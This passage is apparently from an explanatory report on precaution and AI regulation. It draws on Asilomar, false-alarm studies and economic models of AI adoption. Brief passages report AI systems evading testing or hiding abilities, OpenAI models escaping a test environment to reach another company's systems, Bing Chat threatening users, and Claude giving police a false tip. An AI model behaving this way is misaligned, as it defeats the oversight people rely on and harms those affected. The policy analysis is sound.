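Narrow systems come closest to meeting all five conditions. Nolla's acne system has few possible actions, physicians can check them, and patients can see a doctor if the state stops the pilot. The conditions are much less likely to hold for a general-purpose agent with internet access, which may recognise when it is being tested, try to get around its limits and do harm before anyone notices.

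A model's goals matter most for the condition on testing, because a developer who wants to rely on its good behaviour has to know why it behaves well. For the other conditions, people mainly need to know what the model can do and what it can reach. They can inspect its connections directly but must test for its abilities, so a model that hid its abilities could undermine every protection designed around them. By December 2025, AISI had seen no model hide its abilities unprompted. Until developers can rule this out, they can rely less on ability tests by giving a model fewer connections, since a model with an undiscovered skill at breaking into power stations can do little with it on a computer that has no route to one.

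## Has acting before understanding paid off with other technologies?

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species but did not know what the resulting organisms would do. They decided to contain the organisms and limit how well they could survive outside a laboratory. The disaster they feared never happened, and scientists still disagree about whether the biologists should have known that it wouldn't.

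### A voluntary pause

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg and his group at Stanford University were preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. The microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object. He feared that *Escherichia coli* (E. coli), the bacterium most laboratories used, might pick up the virus's genes and infect laboratory workers, since it also lives in the human gut. Berg's group made the combined DNA but did not put it into E. coli, because Berg could not be certain that his staff would be safe.

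By 1973 other researchers had a much easier method, which worked on DNA from almost any organism. In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues to suspend certain experiments until an international meeting had assessed the hazards. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause.

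In February 1975, about 150 scientists, several lawyers and 16 journalists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes a disorderly meeting at which specialists feared that strangers would restrict their work. On the third evening, the lawyers explained how a court might hold the scientists liable for an accident, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might have the final say over their experiments. By noon the next day, the scientists had agreed to resume work with safeguards. Only four or five voted against the final statement, including James Watson, who had signed the letter calling for the pause.

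### Matching the protection to the danger

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, gave ignorance as their reason for caution. They asked researchers to match containment to the estimated risk of each experiment, rather than to stop the work. They admitted that the first estimates would be partly intuitive, so they wanted the strictest protection at the beginning.

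| Estimated risk | Example of an experiment | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from harmless bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | Restricted access, no sucking liquids into tubes by mouth |
| Moderate | Putting random pieces of monkey DNA into bacteria | Gloves, low air pressure to keep germs in, bacteria that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
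| High | Work that could create a severe danger to staff or the public | Air locks, showers, treatment of air and waste |
| Too high for existing protections | Copying genes for toxins | None, so researchers should defer the experiment |

The weakened bacteria were the most original part of the plan. Any that escaped through a failed filter would probably die. The two barriers were unlikely to fail for the same reason, because a broken filter does not make bacteria hardier. Berg and colleagues still told researchers to test the weakened strains rigorously before relying on them. This was good advice, because the bacteria later turned out to be hardier than their designers believed.

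In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States, turned the plan into detailed guidelines. The agency assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and a level of biological containment, from EK1 to EK3. At EK2, researchers had to use bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. At EK3, they also had to test this weakness by feeding the bacteria to animals.

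The NIH's guidelines for recombinant DNA research included a procedure for changing them. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, experts dismissed the fear that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of E. coli, could become a dangerous gut pathogen. The NIH substantially relaxed the guidelines from 1979, and by 2015 they placed few limits on this research.

### What the pause achieved

Scientists learned little about the danger during the seven months between the letter and the meeting. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, recalls that they had little data to base a decision on. Fredrickson points out that they had suspended the experiments that could have supplied the answers. They used the time to work out how to do those experiments more safely, and most of the evidence came after the experiments resumed. They would probably have learned no more from a longer pause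 without experiments.

The pause in recombinant DNA research did little direct harm. The National Library of Medicine says it slowed research briefly. Researchers also had to find or build high-containment laboratories, some spent years defending their work in public, and the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, banned the research for a time. But the pause probably did not delay any medicine by much, since Berg says that useful products took longer than scientists had predicted because genes were harder to manipulate than expected.

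By 2004, scientists had carried out hundreds of millions of these experiments, and Berg knew of no documented hazard to public health. They had also discovered that species exchange genes in nature, so the technique was less novel than it had seemed.

In *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Grace (2015) concludes that the dangers of recombinant DNA research were close to non-existent. The conference therefore cannot be credited with averting them. It did improve general laboratory safety, which had suffered as chemists with little training in handling germs joined the field.

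Grace also asks whether the precautions would have worked if the danger had been real. Containment that is good enough for a recoverable accident can be nearly worthless against an irreversible one. For example, if an organism that causes stomach aches escapes about once a month, procedures that halve that rate prevent half of the stomach aches. But the same procedures would delay disaster by only about a month if a single escape would destroy civilisation.

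### Why the biologists could agree

The researchers who wanted to do the experiments raised the alarm themselves, and Berg thinks this won the public's trust. They also reached a decision before opponents had organised. They had good reasons to compromise, since they wanted to go back to work and feared that politicians would otherwise write the rules.

The organisers also kept the agenda narrow, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people, which would have been much harder to agree on. The group Science for the People objected that biologists should not settle such matters without the public. The NIH could refuse to fund anyone who broke the guidelines, and companies followed them voluntarily.

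Berg doubts that a similar conference could resolve newer disputes, such as those over embryonic stem cells, because money and conflicting moral beliefs now play a larger part. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* identifies only six cases somewhat similar to AI development in which private actors co-ordinated with little government involvement. Such efforts were more likely when the field was small, the risk was easy to see, respected scientists supported action and the government looked ready to step in.

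### Could a bomb set the air on fire?

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the atomic bomb, asked whether the heat of a nuclear explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release more heat, which might ignite the rest of the atmosphere. Hans Bethe's calculations soon suggested that this would not happen, and the Americans tested the first bomb in July 1945.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in a 1946 report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. A fire spreads only if the burning part produces heat faster than it loses it. They compared the two rates and concluded that air at any temperature would radiate energy away faster than fusion could supply it. They still recommended further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

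This case is a poor model of precaution without understanding, because the physicists went ahead thinking they understood the danger well enough to rule it out. The biologists at Asilomar had no theory that could settle their question in the same way, but they could do small experiments and contain the results in a laboratory.

An earlier reassurance from nuclear physics was badly wrong. In 1940 *Scientific American* published an article telling readers not to worry about a nuclear chain reaction blowing up New York. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the analysis of collider risks discussed earlier, examines the article in *Don't Worry*. French scientists had split uranium atoms, releasing particles called neutrons that split a few more atoms. The reaction died out because most of the neutrons were too fast. The French team had warned that this might be true only in the conditions of their experiment,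 but according to the article, most scientists thought it very likely true in general.

Engineers then changed the conditions by building reactors that slowed the neutrons down and bombs that used a form of uranium fast neutrons can split. Sandberg sees the same mistake in claims that AI will stay safe because today's systems are unreliable.

The 1946 argument was stronger than the 1940 one because it covered any temperature a bomb might produce, while the 1940 argument relied on a single arrangement of uranium. A general argument can still omit something, as the Castle Bravo calculation did. If Teller and his colleagues had made a comparable mistake about the atmosphere, nobody would have survived to correct it.

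### Counting the false alarms

Critics of precaution often say that it leads governments to regulate imaginary dangers. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner investigated how often this happens. They collected 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation, then looked for reviews of them by international scientific bodies or, if there were none, by national agencies or in scientific journals.

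They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave scientists at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk was absent. The table gives the totals from their list.

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The science is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
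| Nobody regulated it | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk increased another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms concerned swine flu, irradiated food and a maize disease. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that governments should worry more about the dangers they miss.

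Their review shows that critics often call a danger imaginary when it isn't, but it is weaker evidence that precaution seldom goes wrong. The 88 cases are published complaints rather than a sample of all precautions, so the four false alarms among them don't give an error rate for precaution. Of the 32 cases they classed as either real risks or false alarms, one in eight was a false alarm. If another 32 cases, which are unsettled, all proved harmless, and governments had acted on every one, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 36.

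Many such cases may stay unsettled for a long time because it is hard to show that something is harmless. The International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer in people.

The early rules on recombinant DNA arguably meet both conditions, but they are missing from the list. The NIH imposed them on the researchers it funded, and the danger turned out to be almost nonexistent. Hansen and Tickner could count only precautions that critics had complained about, and a precaution that caused little trouble may attract few complaints.

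### The epidemic that did not come

Swine flu was the most harmful of the four false alarms. In January 1976, a new strain of influenza infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. It resembled the virus behind the pandemic of 1918 and 1919, which had killed tens of millions of people. Officials knew that a major epidemic had followed every previous new strain. President Gerald Ford said "you ought to gamble on the side of caution" and asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country.

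One adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Officials thought distribution would then take too long. In 1957 they had given people only about a quarter of the available doses before large outbreaks began. But they never properly debated the idea at the advisory committee's meeting. They also went ahead after a British study infected six volunteers and produced only mild symptoms in four.

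The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people had the vaccine before the government suspended the programme in December. By then, doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was several times more common among vaccinated people.

Hansen and Tickner think the decision was defensible given what officials knew, and they are probably right about preparing for an epidemic. But making the vaccine and giving it to people were separate decisions. Vaccinating 40 million people was irreversible, while the government could have stored the doses and decided later whether to use them.

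### When a real danger leads to a costly precaution

A precaution against a real danger can do more harm than the danger itself, and a count of false alarms leaves out such cases. After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, Japan's other reactors gradually stopped running and power companies burned more fossil fuel, which made electricity more expensive. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*, found that people used less electricity and that more of them died in very cold weather.

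A 2019 version of the study estimated that higher electricity prices caused at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with about 28% of Japan's population. It concluded that stopping the reactors had contributed to more deaths than the accident itself.

The comparison with the accident doesn't settle whether Japan should have restarted the reactors sooner, because the accident had already happened. The government had to weigh deaths from cold against the harm that running the reactors might do, including the chance of another accident. The estimate also covers only the effect of higher prices, so it leaves out any deaths from the extra air pollution.

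Hansen and Tickner would not call Japan's reactor shutdown a false alarm, since reactors can release radiation. But that distinction does not help a family that cannot afford to heat its home. Japan could have checked the reactors and restarted the safest ones first, but nearly all of them stayed shut for years.

### Slow approval for modified crops

Genetically modified crops come from the same science that biologists discussed at Asilomar, but farmers grow them in open fields. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* points out that much of the thinking from the conference equated physical containment with safety. That idea is little help with crops meant to be grown outdoors.

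Some countries have kept genetically modified crops out of their food supply while accepting medicines made with the same technology. Berg calls this a paradox, but patients can see what they gain from a new medicine, and the modified organisms that make it usually stay in a factory.

Golden Rice is the best-known case of delay. Its inventors announced it in 2000 as a way to prevent vitamin A deficiency, which blinds and kills children in poor countries. The Philippines approved it for commercial growing in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024, citing scientific uncertainty. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that ten years of delay had led to the loss of at least 1.4 million years of life in India.

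Regulation and technical problems both caused the wait. Early versions of the rice contained too little of the nutrient, and breeders had to transfer the trait to local varieties without reducing their yield. The estimate also depends on how many families would have eaten the rice. But if regulation caused only a tenth of the loss, that would be 140,000 years of life, far more than any harm that scientists have linked to eating modified crops.

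Hansen and Tickner listed genetically modified organisms as unsettled in 2013. Three years later, the US National Academies reviewed the evidence and found no substantiated difference in health risk between the genetically modified crops then on sale and ordinary ones. That finding covers only those crops, and it doesn't directly address the argument by Taleb and colleagues, which concerns rare harm that could spread through whole ecosystems.

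### Stopping before anyone has started

Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Known organisms build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can make mirror-image versions of some of these molecules, which are useful in medicine because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of mirror-image molecules.

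A mirror bacterium would be built from mirror images of the molecules found in ordinary bacteria. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create one without compelling evidence that it would be safe. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses that normally attack bacteria probably could not infect it. If it found enough food, it might spread among people, animals and plants. Several of the scientists had previously hoped to make mirror cells themselves.

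The scientists thought the ability to make mirror bacteria was at least ten years away, so restraint meant giving up unusually little. No company was selling mirror bacteria, and no patient depended on them. The scientists wanted research on mirror molecules to continue. At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, researchers discussed which work to restrict. A mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, would help chemists make drugs, but it would also be a step towards a living mirror cell.

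The biologists at Asilomar could start with weakened organisms and relax the rules as they learned. The scientists who fear mirror life oppose learning that way, because one escape might be irreversible. Researchers can still test how immune systems respond to individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce. But if nobody ever creates a mirror bacterium, researchers won't find out for certain whether it would have been dangerous.

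### Why history is hard to use here

Suppose ten groups of scientists each spend $100 million on precautions. Nine of the dangers are imaginary, but the precautions against the tenth prevent $10 billion of damage, ten times what all the groups spent together. A historian would see only ten cases in which scientists worried and no disaster followed.

Lost benefits are almost as hard to see. Nobody can identify a particular person who died in Japan because electricity was expensive, so Neidell and colleagues had to use statistics on prices, temperatures and deaths to detect the effect. When a rule delays an invention everywhere, such as a new medicine, people don't know what they are missing, and researchers may have no similar comparison to measure the loss.

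Authors also choose cases to suit their question. The European Environment Agency's first collection, published in 2001, contained only warnings that governments had ignored. Its editors asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable. Critics of regulation have compiled lists with the opposite slant. A tally of such cases reflects what people chose to record more than how often precaution pays off.

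Individual cases are more useful for showing why some mistaken precautions did little harm. Under the NIH guidelines, most recombinant DNA research continued, so scientists could still benefit from it and learn from it. Japan's idle reactors produced neither electricity nor evidence of how safely they would have run. People could still buy saccharin while it carried a warning label, and regulators could remove the label once they understood the rat studies better. Hansen and Tickner add that the restrictions on irradiated food had little effect on consumers because better hygiene could achieve much the same result.

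These features limit the loss if a danger turns out to be imaginary, but they don't show that a precaution would have worked against a real one. Grace leaves that question open about Asilomar.

AI has fewer of the advantages that helped the biologists agree. Its leading developers are rival companies with a lot of money at stake, and no public funder can stop them by withholding grants. Grace notes that the biologists also focused on experiments that were already possible, while much of the concern about AI involves future systems.

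Governments could still start with strict limits and relax them as evidence accumulates, as Utah is doing with its prescribing pilot. But they would have to be more careful than biologists were about what the evidence covers. Biologists relaxed their rules after years of experience with K-12, a stable strain that laboratories had kept since the 1920s. A regulator who relaxes a rule because one AI model behaved well may soon be applying the relaxed rule to that model's replacement, which may behave differently.

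## Should regulation wait for evidence of harm?

Governments deciding when to regulate AI face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". AI systems are improving quickly, but evidence about their dangers emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Acting early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

David Collingridge, who studied the politics of technology, described the general problem in 1980. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what needs changing. By the time its effects are clear, they depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission in the 1900s, which thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. A law based on that finding would have dealt with the dust but almost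 none of the other effects cars later had.

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) use the history of the internet to argue against waiting for harm. The internet's designers wrote its basic rules for a small group of users who trusted one another. In 1976, researchers warned that most operating systems were so complex that they were very hard to secure. In 1988, a student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It copied itself uncontrollably and infected 5% to 10% of them within a day. The weaknesses remained when the internet became commercial, and by then they were too deeply built in to remove.

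The royal commission had little idea which problem to prevent, but the internet's designers had a specific warning about a known weakness. Early action is therefore easier to justify when somebody can already describe how the harm would happen. Collingridge advised preferring choices that people can easily correct if they turn out to be wrong. That advice applies to regulations as well as technologies.

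### The case for waiting

*Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (2026) is an essay by Anthony Finkelstein, a professor of software systems engineering, president of City St George's, University of London, and former chief scientific adviser to the British government on national security, according to BusinessLDN's *Sir Anthony Finkelstein*. He objects to rules that depend on guesses about what AI will be able to do and how people will use it, but not to regulation in general. He supports precautions against failures that have a credible technical basis, and as a chartered engineer he is used to working under safety laws, some of which carry criminal penalties.

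Finkelstein worries most that precautionary rules can preserve the ignorance that led to them. If a government restricts a system because nobody knows whether it is dangerous, and the restriction stops people from testing it, nobody will know in five years either. The biologists who paused their work before Asilomar faced this problem.

The effects of a rule can also outlast the reasons for it. Suppose a law requires every AI system to send its decisions through particular checking software. Companies would design their products around that software, and removing it could be difficult even after the government repealed the law. The internet's weaknesses became permanent through the same process, except that in this example the mistake is in the rule.

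Finkelstein also expects early rules to favour established companies, because an existing industry can send lobbyists to a hearing and the people who would benefit from a product not yet invented cannot. Large AI companies may welcome restrictions that make it harder for new competitors to raise money. A government that has passed an ambitious law may also feel that it has dealt with AI and pay less attention to ordinary problems that are already hurting people.

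Finkelstein's alternative is an observatory, a body of technical experts who would watch how people use AI and look for harm as it emerges. It would need access to companies' data, reports of accidents and near misses, and a way for the public to raise problems. It would also need a direct route to authorities that could quickly change a system or restrict a particular use. He would let those authorities act on test results and near misses, without waiting for somebody to get hurt.

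The observatory would have to be very fast. Suppose an AI-assisted fraud has 1,000 victims when the observatory notices it, and the number doubles every week. If the authorities stop it after two weeks, there will be 4,000 victims. If they take twelve weeks, about as long as it took Philadelphia's police to learn of Claude's false tip, there will be about 4 million.

Some harms would leave no time to respond. An observatory could learn a lot from many small frauds, but it could help prevent a serious, irreversible first failure only if a test or near miss had given warning. The proposal also requires some regulation before anyone has proved harm, because companies may not hand over data or report accidents unless the law makes them.

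### What counts as evidence

This disagreement is partly about what counts as evidence. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, and wrote that the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". He then asked three leading academics to help develop a better approach. Their working group produced *The California Report*, which takes a broader view of evidence than many of the bill's opponents did.

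Bommasani and colleagues count predictions, simulations, comparisons with past technologies and deliberate attempts to make a system fail as evidence, along with harm that has already happened. They point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage. But that prediction depends on a well-tested theory, and we have no comparable theory of trained networks. For AI, tests that show what a model can do are therefore usually better evidence than forecasts of what it will do.

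They also recommend looking at marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people could already do. A chatbot adds very little if it gives someone instructions they could have found in a minute with a search engine, but it may add a lot if it corrects a beginner's mistakes over several weeks. This comparison keeps a government from blaming AI for old problems, but a regulator who applies it to one model at a time can miss risks that build up over a series of models.

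Bommasani later set out a wider position with Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the critics of extinction forecasts. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), they accept that AI will transform society and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed of the transformation will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations can change. For example, AI may discover promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators find safer and quicker ways to run them.

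Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing AI down can provide valuable time. They object to preserving existing arrangements for their own sake, and give resistance to self-driving cars as an example. Because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they would put more effort into resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. A hospital that repairs its software and keeps paper copies of its records is better protected whether an attack comes from a person, an AI agent or a person using one.

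These are precautions too, since the hospital can take them before anyone knows how a particular model will behave. The argument about slow organisations is more convincing for AI's benefits than for its harms. A hospital needs approval, training and money before using a new system, but a criminal can attack the hospital without any of these. The OpenAI models that escaped from their test environment in July 2026 reached another company's working systems even though that company had not adopted the models.

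### When companies asked for more proof

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) agree that policy needs evidence, but warn that demanding too much of it will lead a government to systematically neglect some dangers.

Evidence of harm can be incomplete, partly because companies choose what to publish. In February 2023, Microsoft released Bing Chat, a web-browsing chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. The company corrected the behaviour but never published a report on its cause, so outside researchers could not learn from the mistake. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Researchers can quickly count how often a model insults an ethnic group, but it is much harder to detect that the model describes members of that group slightly less favourably in thousands of ordinary conversations.

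There is no record of a new kind of disaster until it first happens. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986 and killed its crew. Casper and colleagues think those successes encouraged engineers to neglect safety warnings. Nine successful flights are very weak evidence that a shuttle is safe. If each flight had independently carried a 28% chance of disaster, there would still have been about a 5% chance of nine successes in a row.

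Industries have also exploited uncertainty. By the 1950s, several large studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and one in 1954 found that smokers had a 52% higher death rate. Bommasani and colleagues recount that tobacco manufacturers paid for public statements stressing scientific uncertainty while their private research confirmed the danger. One executive wrote that "doubt is our product". Cigarette packets in the United States carried no warning until 1966, and the first one said only that smoking "may be hazardous". In 1998 the companies settled with American states for at least $200 billion over the next 25 years.

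Oil companies did something similar. In 1968, researchers working for the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, warned it that carbon dioxide could melt ice caps and raise sea levels. In 1980, a Stanford engineer told an industry task force that climate change could halt world economic growth. Six months later, the institute published a booklet that played down the danger and promoted the growth of fossil fuels.

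These cases are only partly comparable to the AI debate. Tobacco and oil companies had good evidence of harm and hid it, whereas AI companies may not know whether their products are harmful. Bommasani and colleagues say they are not suggesting that AI companies have the same motives, and many of those companies have published warnings about their own products. A request for more evidence can also be sincere, and it may be right even if the person making it would profit from delay.

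The cases give governments a strong reason to find out what companies know. If the law had required tobacco companies to publish their research in the 1950s, smokers could have read it decades before lawsuits made it public. Governments could have passed such a law without agreeing on whether to ban cigarettes.

### Rules about what developers do and how they do it

Casper and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may build or release, and process regulation, which limits how they work, for example by requiring them to test their systems and document the results. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is substantive, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation.

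Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule. For example, a government that bans the wrong ingredient removes a useful food from sale and protects nobody. But they argue that it is a reason to pass process rules sooner, because these rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including the five below.

| Measure | What people could learn from it |
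|---|---|
| Developers register their most capable systems with the government, even if they don't plan to release them | Which systems exist |
| Independent evaluators assess each system and publish their methods and findings | Whether the developer's own tests missed something |
| Developers document how they would shut a system down | Whether anyone has planned for an emergency |
| Developers report serious incidents promptly | How safeguards fail in practice |
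| The law protects employees who report violations | What a company might prefer to hide |

Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions and found that none fully required independent assessments in February 2025. The seven were Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Companies have a perverse incentive to avoid writing dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning businesses that if an engineer emails a supervisor about a possible fault, an opposing lawyer could later show the email to a jury. If the law required every developer to document its risks, keeping no record would no longer be the safe choice. Casper and colleagues would also let courts compare a company's documents with those of its competitors, so a careless developer could not claim to have followed normal practice.

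One objection to these rules is that they would burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that large developers have already promised to do many of these things voluntarily. That is less reassuring for small companies without legal departments, but a government could exempt them by applying the rules only to systems that cost a great deal to train. Training cost and computing power are poor measures of danger, but misjudging a system would matter less under a process rule, because the usual result would be some unnecessary paperwork.

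Others fear that reporting requirements will lead to tougher rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that any later rules would come from politicians who had seen the evidence and found it persuasive, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. They assume politicians will interpret the evidence well. A published list of 500 minor incidents could cause a panic, especially if nobody reports the millions of tasks that went smoothly.

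The two kinds of rule are also hard to separate in practice. A law that requires an independent assessment before release is formally a process rule, but if only three organisations can do the work and each has a six-month queue, it delays every new model by six months. An assessment also achieves little if the regulator has no power to act on a bad result. A government that wants protection as well as information eventually has to decide which findings would stop a release.

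Finkelstein starts from the opposite worry to Casper and colleagues, but they recommend much the same first step. Finkelstein's observatory would need the incident reports and access to data that several of Casper and colleagues' measures would provide. They would be more likely to disagree about a model that had done no harm but that tests had shown could help someone make a weapon. Finkelstein would allow action on test results, but he would want a credible technical account of the danger first.

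### Should developers have to prove safety?

Russell proposed a much more demanding rule to the Senate forum in 2023, under which developers would have to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe before release, as the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear power stations do. The burden of proof would be on the developer, so a system would stay off the market if nobody could tell whether it was safe.

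Russell admitted that "safe" was too vague to serve as a legal requirement, so he suggested starting with a few clearly unacceptable behaviours, which he called red lines. Under his proposal, a system must not copy itself, break into other computers, reveal classified national security information, or defame real people. Any system that did would have to come off the market immediately. He thought the rule would also push developers to learn how to predict and control their systems, because they could not sell them otherwise.

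Critics object that nobody knows what a proof of safety for an AI model would look like. If the government enforced the rule literally, it would ban AI development. If it enforced the rule loosely, developers might submit thousands of pages that satisfied officials without showing much about safety, and only large companies could afford to write them. Or developers might prove something narrow, such as that a model never uses a particular insult, which would have little to do with the dangers that prompted the law.

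The objection is strong against a demand for certainty. No developer could honestly promise that a chatbot will never defame someone. Even if it defamed no one in three million test conversations, the developer could conclude, by the rule of three, only that it probably does so in fewer than one conversation in a million.

Regulators approve medicines without requiring certainty about their effects. A drug company has to show that the benefits outweigh the known harms for particular patients at particular doses, so a regulator can approve a drug that occasionally kills someone. If AI developers faced a similar standard, some could meet it. The maker of a system that can only choose between acne creams could show that it will not break into other computers, because separate software stops it from sending anything except a choice of cream. The maker of a general-purpose agent with internet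 access could not show this today.

The rule would then work as a ban on some products and a testing requirement for others. That seems reasonable if the banned products are the ones that could do irreversible harm, but people would lose a lot if the ban covered most of the office assistants and coding agents they already use. Russell's proposal is therefore hard to judge until somebody specifies how much evidence is enough for each red line.

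Models with published weights are especially hard to regulate. Russell would require every copy of an open model to register itself and to contain code that lets a regulator shut it down. Anyone who can edit the software could try to remove that code, so the developer would have to show that the code would survive tampering. A rule that applies at release would also have come too late for the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, which happened during tests and internal work. To cover such incidents, a rule would have to require developers to show that a system is adequately contained before they first run it with access to tools.

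### How fast should AI develop?

In 2024 the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman modelled how quickly a society should adopt a technology that makes industries more productive but might cause a disaster. If the disaster happens, some of the industries that have adopted the technology can't stop using it. Society learns about the danger over time, so adopting the technology slowly lets it learn more before industries make a choice they may not be able to reverse. Acemoglu and Lensman found that adoption should be gradual, usually starting slowly and speeding up as evidence of safety accumulates.

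They find, surprisingly, that society should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. Faster improvement increases the benefits but also the damage if a disaster occurs while many industries depend on the technology. Companies left to themselves would adopt it too quickly, because they would receive most of the benefits while other people would suffer much of the damage.

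This result depends on people learning while they wait. Joshua Gans, another economist, examined what happens if they learn mainly by using AI. Adopting AI faster can then be better, because people discover problems sooner, and the argument is stronger if they can easily stop using it. This is a more precise version of Finkelstein's point about experiments. A company that tries an AI system for sorting invoices can quickly go back to its old method, but publishing a model's weights is irreversible.

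Charles Jones considered extinction in a 2024 paper. He imagined a society that can use AI to grow faster but runs the same risk of extinction every year it does so. It can stop at any time and keep the income it has reached. In the simplest version of his model, the society should continue as long as:

*g* / *δ* > *v*

Here *g* is the yearly growth that AI brings, *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, and *v* is the value people place on a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones put *v* at about 6 for the United States today.

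If AI brings growth of 10% a year and a 1% yearly chance of extinction, another year of AI gives people a gain worth 0.10 of a year's consumption. It also gives them a 1% chance of a loss worth 6 years' consumption, which is an expected loss of 0.06. Both would be permanent, so they can be compared directly. The gain is larger, so in this case the society should continue using AI.

As people become richer, an extra 10% matters less to them compared with staying alive, so *v* rises. Under a common assumption about how quickly extra money loses its value, *v* reaches 10 after 40 years. The expected loss is then also 0.10, and the society should stop. Survivors would be about 55 times richer, but the society would have faced a one-in-three chance of extinction over those 40 years.

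Small changes in the assumptions change the answer. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss is 0.12 from the beginning, and the society should never start. If the value of extra money falls somewhat faster as people get richer than Jones first assumed, the society should stop after four or five years, with a total risk of about 4%. Nobody can tell whether the risk from AI is 1% or 2% a year, so a government can't use the model to decide when to stop. The model does show that people who agree about AI's dangers can still disagree about how fast to go because they value extra wealth differently.

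Jones also found that people should accept a much larger risk if AI would help them live longer, because both the risk and the benefit would then be measured in years of life. Nick Bostrom took this idea further in a 2026 working paper, in which he considered only the interests of people alive now. They will all die eventually without an enormous advance in medicine, so he compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness.

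Suppose the average person has 40 years left, but would have 1,400 if superintelligence went well and cured ageing. A person who wanted only to maximise their expected years of life would then accept up to a 97% chance of dying at once, since a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years. Bostrom still saw a case for delay, because it can make success more likely. In many versions of his model, the best plan was to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully, while researchers worked on the safety of the finished system.

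This conclusion depends heavily on whose interests count. If future generations count too, extinction would be a far greater loss, and a delay of several decades could be worthwhile even if it lowered the risk by only a few percentage points. The calculation also assumes that superintelligence would cure ageing and that nothing else would do so first. Advocates of a long pause still have to accept that some of the more than 60 million people who die every year might have lived if a safe superintelligence had arrived sooner.

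A regulator could also look for a policy that works tolerably well however people learn about the danger. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), Koh and Sanguanmoo studied a regulator who wants the best worst-case result and cannot rely on developers to report their beliefs honestly. A fixed tax on risky research, combined with a strict limit on experimentation, achieves this. The tax makes developers take some account of the harm they might do to others, and the limit restricts the damage if they are too optimistic. Koh and Sanguanmoo compare this to a regulatory sandbox, in which a government lets companies try a new product on a small scale. Utah's limit of 100 patients in the first stage of its acne pilot is similar.

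### Would caution just let someone else take the lead?

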